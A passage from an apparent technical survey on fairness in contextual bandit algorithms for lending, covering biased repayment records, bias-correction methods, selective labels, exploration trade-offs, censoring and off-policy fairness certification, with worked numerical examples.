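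The algorithm can favour a weaker candidate if the recorded outcomes are wrong. Suppose the lender's staff are quicker to write off late loans in group B, so its records understate that group's repayment rate by 0.10. An applicant from group B who would repay with probability 0.75 then appears to have a probability of 0.65, while a rival from group A has a true and recorded probability of 0.70. At first their confidence intervals overlap, and the two have equal chances of being chosen. As loans accumulate, the intervals narrow around 0.65 and 0.70, and the algorithm begins to favour the applicant from group A, who is less likely to repay. It still satisfies δ-fairness with respect to the lender's records, and more data recorded in the same way reinforces the error.

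The defence against attackers does not solve this, because it relies on the total distortion C being small compared with the number of rounds T. An error of 0.10 on every loan to group B keeps adding to C. If half of a million loans went to that group, C would be 50,000, and the regret bound would grow in proportion to T. Lipschitz fairness works a little better, because biased records cannot make the lender violate it. But they can still move the boundary against group B, and the condition does not prevent this if the two groups' features differ a lot.

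A cautious lender could widen every interval by the largest error it thinks possible. With 0.10 added on both sides, the student's interval in the earlier example would reach up to 0.40 and the cook's down to 0.30, so all four candidates would have equal chances. Further loans would shrink the original intervals but not the added margin, so candidates whose recorded rewards differ by less than 0.20 would always stay linked. To do better, the lender has to estimate the bias and remove it from the scores. If the records are accurate but reflect discrimination elsewhere, merit fairness preserves the resulting disadvantage, as equal error rates do.

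## Correcting scores that are biased against one group

Random noise in repayment records averages out as a lender makes more loans, but a bias that distorts every loan in the same direction does not. Gaucher, Carpentier and Giraud (2022), in *The price of unfairness in linear bandits with biased feedback*, study this problem with a simple model of the scores that a learner observes:

y = x·γ + zω + noise

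The features x describe an applicant, and x·γ is the true value of a loan to that person. The group z is +1 for group A and −1 for group B, and ω is the bias. The lender sees only the score y, but its regret depends on the true value.

Suppose the best applicants in group A are worth 0.70, the best in group B are worth 0.75, and ω is 0.1. Their scores average 0.80 for group A and 0.65 for group B, so a lender that trusts the scores always picks group A and loses 0.05 every round, or 50,000 over a million rounds. Interval chaining does not help, as the previous section's example of biased write-offs showed.

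The lender cannot detect the error by making more loans to the same two kinds of applicant. Scores of 0.80 and 0.65 are consistent with a bias of 0.1, but they fit just as well if there is no bias and the applicants from group A are better by 0.15. The lender must either make a further assumption or stop comparing people across groups. It can assume that the groups are equally good on average, or it can assume that features mean the same thing in both groups and use weaker applicants to measure the bias.

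### Assuming equal averages

*Group Fairness in Bandits with Biased Feedback* (Schumann, Lang and colleagues, 2022) describes a lender that sees a down payment immediately but the final repayment only years later. Down payments understate the true value of one group, while final repayments do not. The paper assumes that the average true reward is the same in both groups, so any gap between their average scores must be bias. If the average score is 0.70 in group A and 0.50 in group B, the lender adds 0.20 to every score in group B. The best applicants in group B then rise from 0.65 to 0.85 and rank above group A applicants who score 0.80.

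The algorithm makes this correction using applicants' features, while it is still learning. Each round, one applicant arrives from each of several classes, such as young women, young men, older women and older men, and the lender picks one. In round t, the algorithm picks at random with probability 1/t^(1/3), which adds up to about 15,000 random loans over a million rounds. Otherwise, it fits a linear model to the past scores of each class and another to the pooled scores of each group. For an applicant from the disadvantaged group, it takes the class model's prediction, subtracts the prediction of that group's pooled model and adds the prediction of the other group's pooled model. It then adds a margin for the uncertainty in these estimates and lends to the applicant with the highest total, much as UCB would.

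Because the correction depends on features, it can be larger for some applicants than for others. The lender can also use its coefficients to see which features are associated with the bias, and then look for the source outside the algorithm. The proven bound on true regret is of order T^(2/3), ignoring logarithms and the numbers of features and classes. With more than two groups, the designer has to supply the average true reward that every group should be centred on, which Schumann and colleagues call a strong assumption.

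The correction compares the two groups at the same features, so it goes wrong if, say, men with a given income are better risks than women with that income, even if the overall averages match. The pooled models also learn mostly from the classes that the lender picks most often. Once the lender mostly picks one class from each group, the correction may push those two classes towards equal scores instead of equalising the groups.

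Schumann and colleagues ran simulations with ten classes, five of them in the disadvantaged group, over 1,000 rounds. The bias coefficients averaged 10, and the noise had a standard deviation of 1. After the early exploration, the algorithm chose the disadvantaged group about half the time, and its true regret was about as low as that of an ordinary learner measured on the biased rewards. A method that chose a group by coin toss and then picked the class that looked best within it did poorly. As the number of classes grew, interval chaining became fairer between groups, but only because it linked many classes and chose among them at random, and its regret rose steeply.

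The paper also uses two real datasets. The first is a survey of household incomes in the Philippines, divided into ten classes by the sex of the household's head and five age bands, with household income as the reward. Households headed by women often had higher incomes, probably because many Filipino women work abroad and send money home, so the experiment treated households headed by men as the disadvantaged group. The second is COMPAS, divided into six classes by race and age, with the score for violent reoffending as the reward. In both, the share of choices going to the disadvantaged group approached 50%. The algorithm lost little biased reward compared with an ordinary learner, and the coin toss lost much more.

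These results show that the algorithm can balance its choices between groups with little loss of reward, but not that it finds the better candidates. Nobody can calculate true regret on either dataset, because neither contains an unbiased reward. In the Philippine data the income gap is probably real, in which case the algorithm removed a true difference as if it were bias. An earlier preprint by Schumann, Lang and colleagues (2020), *Group Fairness in Bandit Arm Selection*, used the same algorithm, bound and datasets, but presented the aim as choosing groups equally often or in proportion to their size. The 2022 version focused on biased feedback and added the coin-toss comparison. A 50% share of choices is good evidence that the algorithm achieves the earlier aim, but it supports the claim that the algorithm corrects bias only if the groups really are equal.

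### Paying to measure the bias

Gaucher and colleagues do not assume that the groups are equally good. Instead they assume that each feature is worth the same in both groups and that the bias is a constant. An applicant who would never be the lender's first choice can then help to measure it. Suppose the same three types of applicant turn up every round:

| Type | Group | Steady salary | Business income | True value | Average score |
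|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 2 | B | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| 3 | A | 0 | 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

Type 3 has 0.4 times the business income of type 2 and nothing else, so a loan to type 3 must be worth 0.4 times as much. Removing the bias from the scores gives 0.40 − ω for type 3 and 0.65 + ω for type 2. Setting 0.40 − ω equal to 0.4 × (0.65 + ω) gives ω = 0.1, so the lender now knows type 2 is the best.

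This works only if no weighted sum of the features equals z for every type. If there are only types 1 and 2, salary minus business income equals z, so the lender cannot separate the effect of the features from the effect of the bias.

Measuring the bias reduces the lender's reward, because each loan to type 3 earns 0.45 less than a loan to type 2. To tell which group has the better applicants, the lender has to know ω to within 0.025. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, as in the paper, this takes more than 3,000 loans to type 3 and loses about 1,400 in reward. A lender that ignored the bias would lose that much in about 28,000 rounds, so a lender that expects to make only 10,000 loans is better off not measuring the bias this precisely.

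An ordinary learner would stop lending to type 3 once the data showed that type 3 was weak, and would never find ω. Gaucher and colleagues' algorithm, Fair Phased Elimination, separates estimating ω from comparing types within a group. It works in phases, halving the allowed error ε each time. Everyone in a group has the same bias, so it compares raw scores within each group and drops types that score more than 3ε below the group's best. It then makes separate loans to estimate ω with the same precision, using the mix of types that should do this at the lowest loss. That mix can include types it has already dropped. After removing the estimated bias, it drops a whole group if the group's best type is more than 4ε behind the other's. If neither group has been dropped when ε reaches a set threshold, it stops estimating and, in the remaining rounds, picks the type that looks best.

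The threshold balances two losses. Measuring ω to within ε takes about 1/ε² loans, each of which may lose a fixed amount. After stopping, the lender may choose the wrong group and lose about ε in each remaining round. The total over T rounds, 1/ε² + εT, is smallest when ε is about T^(−1/3), which gives regret of order T^(2/3). Without bias, regret is of order √T. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, regret is 10,000 with bias and 1,000 without it.

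Gaucher and colleagues prove that, for some sets of applicants described by two or more features, no algorithm can improve on this rate by more than a small logarithmic factor. In their bound, regret also grows with the cube root of κ, the number of observations needed to estimate ω with a variance of 1. κ is 1 in the example above, the lowest possible value, and is large when the groups' features barely overlap. If a boundary separates the groups and the nearest applicant is 82% as far from it as the furthest, κ is 100 and regret is about 4.6 times as high as when κ is 1.

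The problem is hardest when the two groups' best applicants are nearly equal. If one group's best applicant is far ahead, a rough estimate of ω is enough, and the problem can be no harder than an ordinary bandit problem. The size of the bias does not affect the bound. Measuring a bias of 0.5 to within 0.025 takes as many loans as measuring a bias of 0.1 to the same precision.

### Ranking people within their own group

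A constant bias does not change the order of people within a group, so a lender can compare each applicant with others in the same group without having to measure the bias. *Group Meritocratic Fairness in Linear Contextual Bandits* (Grazzi, Akhavan and colleagues, 2022) defines an applicant's relative rank as the share of their group with a lower expected reward. Under this definition, a policy is fair if it always picks the applicant with the highest relative rank. One example in the paper is a university hiring researchers from different disciplines. Citation counts vary so much between fields that comparing them directly makes little sense, but being in the top 5% of one's own field means something similar in every field.

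The lender does not know these ranks at the start, so Grazzi and colleagues measure its fair regret, which is the difference in rank between the best-ranked applicant and the chosen one, summed over all rounds. A fair regret of 100 over 10,000 rounds means that the chosen applicant ranked, on average, one percentage point below the best-ranked one.

Their algorithm, Fair-Greedy, splits its past rounds into two halves. It uses the loans from the first half to estimate how features predict reward. It then uses this estimate to predict a reward for everyone who applied in the second half, including those it rejected, which gives a distribution of predicted rewards for each group. Finally, it ranks each current applicant within their group's distribution and picks the one with the highest rank. The ranking step doesn't need outcomes for rejected applicants, but the first step still learns only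 from applicants who received loans.

A greedy lender normally risks no longer learning about some groups, as in the first example of this reference. Fair-Greedy avoids this under the assumption that one applicant arrives from each of K groups, the applicants' features are independent of each other, and rewards vary continuously. Each group is then equally likely to supply the top-ranked applicant, so each keeps getting about 1/K of the loans and the lender keeps learning about all of them. With d features, fair regret is at most of order K³ + √(dT), ignoring logarithms, so the average shortfall in rank shrinks towards zero as T grows.

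Under the same assumption, the policy satisfies demographic parity, but unlike a lottery it still picks strong applicants within each group. However, it can earn less ordinary reward. If every applicant in one group is better than every applicant in the others, the policy that maximizes reward always picks from that group, while a rank-based policy picks from each group equally often. The rank-based policy's ordinary regret then grows in proportion to T, even if its fair regret is low.

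In a simulation with four groups and very different reward distributions, fair regret grew more slowly than T, as the theory predicts, while ordinary regret grew in proportion to T but stayed below the regret of choosing at random. Grazzi and colleagues also used US census records. Each round offered ten candidates from the six largest ethnic groups, and the learner tried to choose people with high incomes. Fair-Greedy had the lowest fair regret and selected roughly the same percentage of candidates from every group. Two ordinary learners selected smaller percentages from four of the six groups. The rewards were incomes predicted by a linear model plus a little noise, so the assumption of linear rewards held by construction, and real incomes would be a harder test.

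### The same applicants, different choices

Suppose true values are spread evenly from 0.45 to 0.75 in group A and from 0.10 to 0.90 in group B. The average true values are 0.60 and 0.50, and with ω at 0.1 the average scores are 0.70 and 0.40. On Monday, an applicant from group A with a true value of 0.70 competes with one from group B with a true value of 0.75. On Tuesday, an identical applicant from group A competes with one from group B with a true value of 0.65. The table gives each method's figures for A and B once it has enough data.

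| What the lender compares | Monday | Choice | Tuesday | Choice | B's share of loans over many rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 0.80 and 0.65 | A | 0.80 and 0.55 | A | 13% |
| Scores with group averages equalised | 0.80 and 0.95 | B | 0.80 and 0.85 | B | 50% |
| Scores with the measured bias removed | 0.70 and 0.75 | B | 0.70 and 0.65 | A | 38% |
| Rank within the group | 83% and 81% | A | 83% and 69% | A | 50% |

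Only the lender that measures the bias picks the more valuable applicant on both days. Equalising averages and comparing ranks both give group B half of the loans, but to different people. Group A's values lie close together, so 0.70 ranks near the top of the group although it is only 0.10 above the average.

If the aim is to make the most valuable loans, measuring the bias is the best method here. A lender that also wants to offset discrimination elsewhere may prefer equal averages or ranks, just as it might prefer parity, but it should disclose that it is doing more than correcting its records.

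### When the assumption is false

In the table, the lender that equalises averages overcorrects by 0.10. It will always favour an applicant from group B who is up to 0.10 worse than the rival from group A. The lender cannot detect this mistake from its scores, because average scores of 0.70 and 0.40 fit both true averages of 0.60 and 0.50 with a bias of 0.10 and equal true averages of 0.55 with a bias of 0.15. Schumann and colleagues note that the method can allow for a known difference between the groups. Somebody then has to choose that difference, which raises further ethical questions.

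Data can test more of what Gaucher and colleagues assume. The lender can check from the features alone whether they determine the group. If it has more types of applicant than unknowns, it can also test whether features are worth the same in both groups. In the example with three types, the scores fit that assumption, but they would also fit if there were no bias and business income were worth more in group A. A further applicant from group A with 0.8 units of business income would score 0.70 in the first case and 0.80 in the second.

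The algorithm cannot distinguish bias from a real group difference that the recorded features don't capture, however many scores it receives. Suppose members of group A are better risks, by 0.2, than members of group B with the same recorded features, perhaps because relatives help them through a bad month. This difference has exactly the same effect on the scores as an ω of 0.1, so the algorithm removes it as bias.

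Ranks can be computed without estimating the bias, but they depend on who applies. If the lender's advertisements reach only the wealthiest members of group B, an average applicant from that group is a good risk but gets a rank of 50%. Ranks also preserve any bias within a group, for example if staff are harsher on older women in group B than on younger ones. The lender can test whether applicants' features are independent across groups, because it records the features of everyone who applies. It cannot use data to determine whether people with equal ranks deserve equal treatment.

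The bias may also change as the lender or employer makes decisions. *On Mitigating Affinity Bias through Bandits with Evolving Biased Feedback* (Faw, Caramanis and Hoffmann, 2025) models an employer whose past recruits assess new candidates and prefer people like themselves. The observed reward is the true reward multiplied by a factor that rises with the group's share of past hires. Suppose two groups have true rewards of 0.4 and 0.6, and the factor equals the share. If the weaker group makes up 80% of past hires, the observed rewards are 0.32 and 0.12, and each further hire from that group increases the bias. In simulations with these true rewards over 20,000 rounds, UCB and two other standard learners often chose the weaker group more than half the time, especially when it had a head start.

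Their remedy is to hire from all the groups in turn, and to drop a group only when it is clearly behind. With equal shares, the observed rewards become 0.2 and 0.3, which are too low but in the right order. Faw and colleagues prove that this is close to the best possible, even though the employer does not know how strong the bias is. Knowing its exact strength would help only partly, because dividing the score by the factor removes the bias but also multiplies the noise, by 100 for a group with 1% of past hires. The method assumes that the factor depends on a group's share in the same way for every group. If assessors were harsher on one group even at equal shares, taking turns would not correct for it.

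A lender that doubts all of these assumptions can look for evidence outside the scores. If the bias comes from staff who write off late loans too early, an independent auditor could re-examine a random sample of loans. About 550 from each group would be enough to estimate an error rate of 10% to within 2.5 percentage points. The audit would not require the lender to make deliberately bad loans or to assume anything about how the groups compare, but it could cover only loans the lender had made.

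## Equalising error rates when rejected applicants' outcomes are hidden

With selective labels, a lender cannot calculate its error rates directly from its own records. It has to estimate them some other way or lend to some people it would normally refuse.

### Equal in the records, unequal in the population

Records of a policy's own loans cannot show whether it meets equal opportunity. Everyone recorded as repaying had been accepted, so the true positive rate calculated from these records is 100% in every group. The measured gap between groups is therefore zero under any policy, as *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* proves.

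A more plausible test is to count how many of the people who were accepted under an earlier policy and repaid would also be accepted under a new rule. Suppose 100 people apply from each group, 60 in group A and 40 in group B would repay, and the lender's staff used to screen group B more harshly.

| People who would repay | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the staff | 50 | 20 |
| Of these, accepted by the new rule | 40 | 16 |
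| True positive rate in the records | 80% | 80% |
| Refused by the staff | 10 | 20 |
| Of these, accepted by the new rule | 2 | 4 |
| True positive rate among all applicants | 70% | 50% |

The new rule passes the test, yet a good borrower has a 70% chance of a loan in group A and a 50% chance in group B. In both groups, the rule accepts 80% of the good borrowers the staff accepted and 20% of those the staff refused. The gap arises because the staff refused half of the good borrowers in group B but only a sixth of those in group A.

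Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, call this remaining gap residual unfairness. It equals the amount by which the records overstate one group's true positive rate minus the same amount for the other group, here 30 points minus 10. They prove that, under certain conditions, it harms the group that the old policy screened more harshly. They also simulated 100,000 loan applicants, described by their numbers of bank accounts and missed payments. Equalising true positive rates on the approved loans always gave the disadvantaged group a higher cut-off than equalising them among all applicants would have. The scores were the best possible from those features, so the unfairness came entirely from setting the cut-offs on approved loans alone.

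If the lender has kept the features of everyone who applied, it can give more weight to accepted applicants who resemble the refused ones. This works only if the old policy accepted at least a few of every kind of applicant.

Another option is to fill in the missing outcomes with a model's predictions. In the example, the new rule refuses 20 good borrowers from group B. If a model predicts that only 8 of the refused applicants would have repaid, the measured true positive rate is 20 out of 28, or 71%, and the gap between the groups seems to disappear. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* shows that the error in the measured rate grows with the share of the group the lender rejects and with the model's average error on those people. Both are likely to be larger for a group the lender knows little about.

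Without predictions, the records provide very little information. If the new rule accepts 25 people from group B and 20 of them repay, the true positive rate could be anything from 21%, if all 75 refused applicants would have repaid, to 100%, if none would. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) studies what can still be learned from such records about the best available combinations of accuracy and fairness. A lender that is still making decisions can also collect the missing outcomes.

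### Accepting everyone first

Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues (2020), in *Equal Opportunity in Online Classification with Partial Feedback*, give an algorithm that collects these outcomes at the start. With probability at least 1 − δ, the lender's policy must keep the gap between the groups' false positive rates, measured across the whole population, within a tolerance in every round. The same results apply to false negative rates, and equalising those gives equal opportunity. Regret is the number of mistakes (loans to defaulters and refusals of people who would repay) beyond those made by the best policy with a gap of at most γ.

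The lender begins by accepting everyone. Every would-be defaulter in both groups gets a loan, so both false positive rates are 100% and the gap between them is zero. This policy meets the constraint before the lender has any outcome data, and it lets the lender see outcomes for a random sample of all applicants.

It then uses this sample to estimate the gap for each policy it might adopt, and discards those whose gap exceeds γ by more than a margin for sampling error. A policy can be a random mixture of rules, though the best policy never needs more than two because there is only one constraint. Mixing can also produce a useless policy that satisfies the constraint. A rule that accepts all women and no men has a gap of 1, and so does its opposite. A lender that picks one of the two with equal probability for each applicant has a gap of zero, but it accepts every applicant with probability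 one half, whether or not they would repay.

In the remaining rounds, a contextual bandit algorithm chooses among the policies that passed. It favours those that seem to make few mistakes but varies its choices enough to keep comparing them. To estimate how a policy would have done without using it, the algorithm weights each result by the inverse of the probability of the decision that produced it, so a result from a decision with a one-in-ten chance counts ten times. Later loans improve the estimates of accuracy, but the list of permitted policies does not change after the first phase.

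The length of that phase determines the balance between regret and fairness. A sample of n loans measures the gap to within about 1/√n. If n is of order T^(2α), the slack, or the amount by which the gap may exceed γ, is of order T^(−α). Each of these loans may be a mistake, so regret is of order T^(2α). The bandit phase adds about √T in any case, so setting α below 1/4 gains nothing. At α = 1/2 the lender accepts everybody for the whole period. For 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, the figures are:

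| α | Regret | Slack |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 100 | 0.10 |
| 1/3 | 464 | 0.046 |
| 1/2 | 10,000 | 0.01 |

If γ is 0.05 and α is 1/4, for example, the lender is compared with the best policy whose gap is at most 0.05, but may use policies with gaps of up to 0.15. Halving this slack of 0.10 requires four times as many exploratory loans.

A simpler lender could explore for a while and then use whichever fair policy looked best. After 100 exploratory loans, it would know each policy's error rate only to within about 0.1, so it could make about 1,000 extra mistakes over 10,000 rounds. Its best compromise is to explore for about 464 rounds, which gives the same figures as α = 1/3. The bandit can reach a regret of 100 because it keeps learning about accuracy.

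Bechavod and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this trade-off in general. They construct two almost identical populations and two accurate rules, where the first rule has equal false positive rates only in the first population and the second only in the second. Telling the populations apart takes about 1/s² rounds, where s is the permitted slack. Until then, the lender can be confident of complying only if it often accepts everyone or refuses everyone, and both policies are inaccurate. If s is T^(−α), the lender uses these inaccurate policies in about T^(2α) rounds.

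Unlike δ-fairness, this guarantee needs no assumption about how features relate to repayment. It does assume that applicants who would default make up a reasonable share of the pool in each group, because the lender estimates false positive rates from them alone. Of 100 exploratory loans divided equally between the groups, about 20 in group A and 30 in group B would default. For a rule with false positive rates of around 0.3, the 95% confidence interval for the gap between groups would be about ±0.26, or ±0.12 with 464 loans. If group B made up 5% of applicants, 100 loans would include only about three of its defaulters. The table shows how regret and slack change with α, but a real lender should therefore expect larger values than it lists.

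The guarantee also requires every applicant to come from one fixed distribution, because the first sample has to represent everyone who applies later. Suppose the lender's rule is to accept anyone who earns over 30,000, and at first 20% of would-be defaulters in each group earn that much. If wages then rise in group A's industries and that share becomes 40% in group A, the gap between the groups goes from zero to 0.20. The algorithm does not recheck its list of rules, and new records contain no outcomes for the defaulters it refuses. Seeing every outcome would not fully solve this. Bechavod and colleagues cite an earlier result showing that, if an adversary chooses the applicants, it can be impossible even with full feedback to equalise both error rates on average over time, although each available rule equalises them when used alone.

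### Spreading exploration over time

The lender can collect the missing outcomes more gradually if it gives everyone some chance of a loan. Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, show that a strict cut-off may never come down if nobody above it defaults, because many standard learning methods then have no error to correct. In a simulation with FICO scores, the lender began with a fixed cut-off, then fitted a model to the repayments it saw and accepted people with an estimated chance of repaying of at least 70%. Initial cut-offs of 650 or more led to almost useless decisions, however much data the lender collected. Those decisions also satisfied demographic parity, presumably because the lender accepted hardly anyone from either group.

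One remedy is to give every kind of applicant a positive probability of acceptance. For example, a policy can accept everyone the model scores at zero or above, with the probability falling smoothly below zero, to 27% at a score of −1 and 5% at −3. Weighting each loan by the inverse of its acceptance probability gives unbiased estimates of profit and group rates for any other policy. These estimates can be noisy, because one loan at a score of −3 counts as about 21 applicants.

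Kilbertus and colleagues tested such policies on the COMPAS data, with release from custody as the positive decision. After 200 updates, the policies had higher utility and smaller gaps in acceptance rates than cut-off rules, even without a fairness penalty. Counting the utility lost to exploration, they were ahead after about 100 updates. The data probably already lacked outcomes for some defendants, so the test could not measure performance on all of them. The method can penalise gaps between groups but gives no high-probability guarantee for each round.

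Whether a lender gains from continuing to explore depends on how much it values later profits. Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, considers a single class of applicants whom the lender cannot tell apart. If the lender discounts later profits, the best policy needs no randomness. The lender accepts the whole class at first, even if the estimated repayment rate is slightly below break-even, and raises the cut-off as evidence accumulates. Once the estimate falls below the current cut-off, the lender permanently stops lending to that class. A chance run of defaults can therefore permanently exclude a creditworthy class under this optimal policy. A lender that cares only about average profit over an unlimited future should always accept applicants with positive probability.

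Keswani, Mehrotra and Celis (2024), in *Fair Classification with Partial Feedback*, object to accepting everyone at the start because a bank is unlikely to tolerate heavy losses in some years for the sake of information. Their method limits the share of accepted applicants who default in each round. The lender applies its model to familiar kinds of applicants and then accepts as many unfamiliar ones as the limit allows. Suppose the limit is 15% and the lender expects 10% of the familiar applicants it accepts to default. If it accepts 85 familiar applicants, it can also accept 5 unfamiliar ones, because even if all 5 default, the expected total is 13.5 defaults among 90 loans, or 15%. The lender can choose unfamiliar applicants who look promising and give extra weight to groups it has little data on.

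The proof requires the number of applicants in each round to be proportional to the number of possible feature combinations. Ten yes-or-no features and two groups give 2,048 combinations. The experiment used records of about 251,000 Californians and treated an income above $50,000 as repayment. Race was the protected attribute. A repaid loan earned $200 and an unpaid one cost $500.

| Method | Average revenue per round | Share of accepted who default | Gap in true positive rates |
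|---|---|---|---|
| Capped exploration with fairness constraints | $74,100 | 15% | 0.06 |
| No exploration, with a fairness constraint | $71,100 | 14% | 0.11 |
| Positive chance for everyone | $44,900 | 12% | 0.09 |
| Every outcome visible, no fairness constraint | $75,700 | 14% | 0.12 |

A lender using capped exploration earned nearly as much as one that could see every outcome. The lender that saw every outcome had the largest gap, so complete data alone did not make its decisions fair. The evidence that exploration narrows the gap is weaker than it appears in the table, because the gaps have standard errors of 0.04 to 0.08. On a smaller German credit dataset, the gap between men and women was 0.06 with or without capped exploration. Also, the fairness constraints in these tests targeted acceptance rates, so any improvement in true positive rates was a by-product.

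Lee and colleagues explore only among applicants about whom the model is uncertain, those between the levels of clear rejection and clear acceptance. The simplest version picks from these applicants at random, and a second favours those with higher predicted repayment. A third picks only those whose 95% confidence interval includes the acceptance threshold. If the threshold is 0.50, an applicant with a prediction of 0.45 ± 0.10 may get a loan, but one with 0.45 ± 0.02 will not. Groups with little data therefore get more of these chances, although the rule does not use group membership.

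In ten quarters of simulated lending, the three versions performed much alike, so targeting uncertainty brought no visible benefit over picking at random. A fourth method, which trains the model on observed profits plus an estimated value for refused applicants, did much better. It reduced the gaps without lowering cumulative profit when the data contained moderate historical and measurement bias, though it earned slightly less than the others when the data were unbiased. The published training formula credits the lender with the expected profit on loans it refused, so training can increase the total by predicting higher repayment for refused applicants. These higher predictions help when the records understate how often group B repays, but they are not based on any new evidence about the refused applicants.

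### People the lender never learns about

Chien, Roberts and Ustun (2023), in *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems*, study the extreme case of selective labels, in which a system refuses everyone with certain features at every update and never observes their outcomes. They call this censoring. A lender that does this cannot find out whether its refusals are right. Chien and colleagues estimate that about 26 million Americans face a version of this problem, unable to get credit without a credit history or to build a history without credit.

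Censoring can begin when the training data omit a group or contain poor-quality data about it, when the lender temporarily tightens its criteria, or when the population shifts. In one example, 70 of 100 people in a subgroup would repay, but errors in the records turn 28 of the 70 into defaults. The recorded repayment rate is therefore 42%, so a model with a 50% cut-off rejects all 100.

Ordinary measures of accuracy do not reveal the problem when they are calculated only on the outcomes a lender collects. A common measure, AUC, is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen borrower who repays above one who defaults. Chien and colleagues simulated a lender whose training data contained no good borrowers from a group making up 15% of applicants. Its AUC on the outcomes it collected was 0.811, slightly better than the 0.795 of a lender with representative data. But on the whole population,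 its AUC was 0.660, compared with 0.756 for the other lender.

After twelve periods of retraining, the approval rate for the excluded group was still zero. With representative data it would have been 59%. Approving 1% of refused applicants at random raised the rate to 15%, and favouring those with the lowest scores raised it to 21%.

They also tested recourse, which means telling refused applicants what they could change to be accepted. Recourse raised the group's approval rate to 42%, or to 53% when combined with random approvals. But the simulation assumed every refused applicant made the suggested changes. Recourse works best when the features actually affect repayment. In the setup with the most features, recourse got only 8% of the excluded group accepted, compared with 27% for random approvals, and the suggested changes made people more likely to default.

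Random approvals reach small groups slowly. If a group makes up 1% of refusals and the lender approves one of every 100 refused applicants at random, it will approve an average of one member of the group for every 10,000 refusals, and one loan is far too few to change the model.

### Objections to lending at random

The most direct objection to accepting applicants without selection is the cost. With the profits and losses that Keswani and colleagues assume, and half of all applicants likely to default, accepting 100 people this way loses $15,000 and accepting 464 loses about $70,000. A regret bound that counts every mistake equally does not reflect these losses, because a default costs two and a half times as much as a missed good loan. Capping defaults in each round limits the loss but slows learning about the people the lender knows least about.

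Borrowers can lose as well. Chien and colleagues point out that applicants may take an offer as a sign that they can afford the loan, and a default then damages their credit record. Favouring applicants with the lowest scores helped the excluded group more than uniform random approvals did, but it also gave the most loans to people who were predicted to default.

Random decisions are hard to explain to applicants who have a right to know why the lender refused them. Lee and colleagues consider the legal risk highest when decisions have a large impact, when it is crucial to treat similar individuals similarly, or when there are few decisions in a short period. Even where the law allows randomness, customers may think it unfair, especially if they are unfamiliar with the method of drawing lots.

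One reply is to randomise only in the applicant's favour. One policy from Kilbertus and colleagues accepts everyone with a score of zero or more, so it never refuses anyone its current model predicts will be profitable. Nobody loses a loan because of the randomisation, but two identical applicants who score below zero can still get different decisions.

A lender can avoid the lottery by using a form of UCB, also described by Lee and colleagues, that accepts every applicant whose confidence interval extends above the threshold. Identical applicants who apply at the same time then get the same answer, and the lender can explain that it knew too little about such cases to refuse them. But the lender never sees outcomes for the people it confidently refuses, so it cannot estimate its error rates across the whole population. Accepting everyone for a limited period provides those outcomes and treats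 all applicants during that period alike, though someone who applies a day after it ends may get a different answer.

Never exploring also does harm, so for small loans it seems defensible to accept every applicant for a short period or to explore up to a cap. The case for exploring is much weaker for bail, where even Kilbertus and colleagues reject releasing defendants at random.

### Loans that are still running

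All of these methods assume that the lender soon learns whether an accepted applicant repays. If many loans are still running, their outcomes are right-censored, but the lender can compare how long borrowers go without defaulting. If one borrower defaulted in month 4 and another is still paying in month 11, the second has lasted longer, whatever happens next. A third borrower, who has been paying for only two months, cannot yet be ranked against the first. Zhang and Weiss use only pairs whose order is known. For each group, they measure how often the model gave the higher risk to the borrower who defaulted sooner, and they treat a difference between groups as unfair.

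*Towards Fair Predictions* (2026) adds comparisons between groups, because a model can rank people well within each group and still wrongly rank members of group B as riskier than members of group A. It also reweights the observed cases to make up for those cut off early. *Fair Decision-making Under Uncertainty* (2023) calculates a range for such scores from the worst and best possible outcomes of the unfinished cases. If a model ranks 40 of 50 known pairs correctly and 10 more pairs are undecided, its final score will lie between 67% and 83%. A group with newer loans has more undecided pairs and a wider range, so an apparent gap between groups may only reflect the age of the loans. Even complete outcomes would not explain a gap, because statistical measures cannot distinguish between the mechanisms that might have produced it, however much data there is (*Causal Fairness for Survival Analysis*,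 2026).

Delay also makes exploration more expensive. The lender that Bechavod and colleagues describe learns each outcome before the next applicant arrives. With three-year loans, it would have to wait three years for the last results from its 100 exploratory loans. Until then, it could be sure of equal false positive rates only by giving every applicant the same chance of a loan. It could stop lending, or keep accepting everyone and make far more than 100 exploratory loans. It could also use missed payments in the first few months as a substitute for default. But if late payers in one group catch up more often than those in the other, equalising error rates for missed payments will not equalise them for defaults.

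## Certifying a policy from past records before it is used

A lender with records of finished loans can use their outcomes to design a new policy and check it for fairness before launch. But the records show the results of decisions made under an older policy, and the new policy would lead to different decisions.

### Reusing an old policy's loans

Suppose the records contain 1,000 applicants of one type, and the old policy accepted each of them with probability 0.2. Of the 200 who got loans, 150 repaid and 50 defaulted. The lender earned half a unit on each repaid loan and lost half a unit on each default, for a total profit of 50 units. A new policy would accept the same applicants with probability 0.8, four times as often. The lender therefore counts each loan four times and estimates that the new policy would have earned 200 units, or 0.2 per applicant.

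This method is called importance weighting. For n records with features xᵢ, decision aᵢ and reward rᵢ, the estimated reward of a new policy π is

(1/n) Σᵢ [π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / π₀(aᵢ | xᵢ)] × rᵢ

where π₀ is the old policy and the ratio in square brackets is the weight. Refusals have weights too, here 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, but they earn nothing. Estimating one policy's results from another policy's data is known as off-policy estimation. The exploring lenders of the previous section also weighted their loans in this way, but they chose their acceptance probabilities with later learning in mind.

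The estimate is right on average if the lender knows π₀ and π₀ had some chance of taking every action the new policy might take. As with the exploring lenders, the estimate is noisy when some weights are large.

### RobinHood

Metevier, Giguere and colleagues (2019), in *Offline Contextual Bandits with High Probability Fairness Guarantees*, present RobinHood, an algorithm that returns a policy only if the records show with high confidence that it is fair. The user first writes a function g that measures a policy's unfairness, scaled so that a policy counts as fair if g is at most zero. For demographic parity with an allowed gap of 0.10,

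g = |acceptance rate in A − acceptance rate in B| − 0.10

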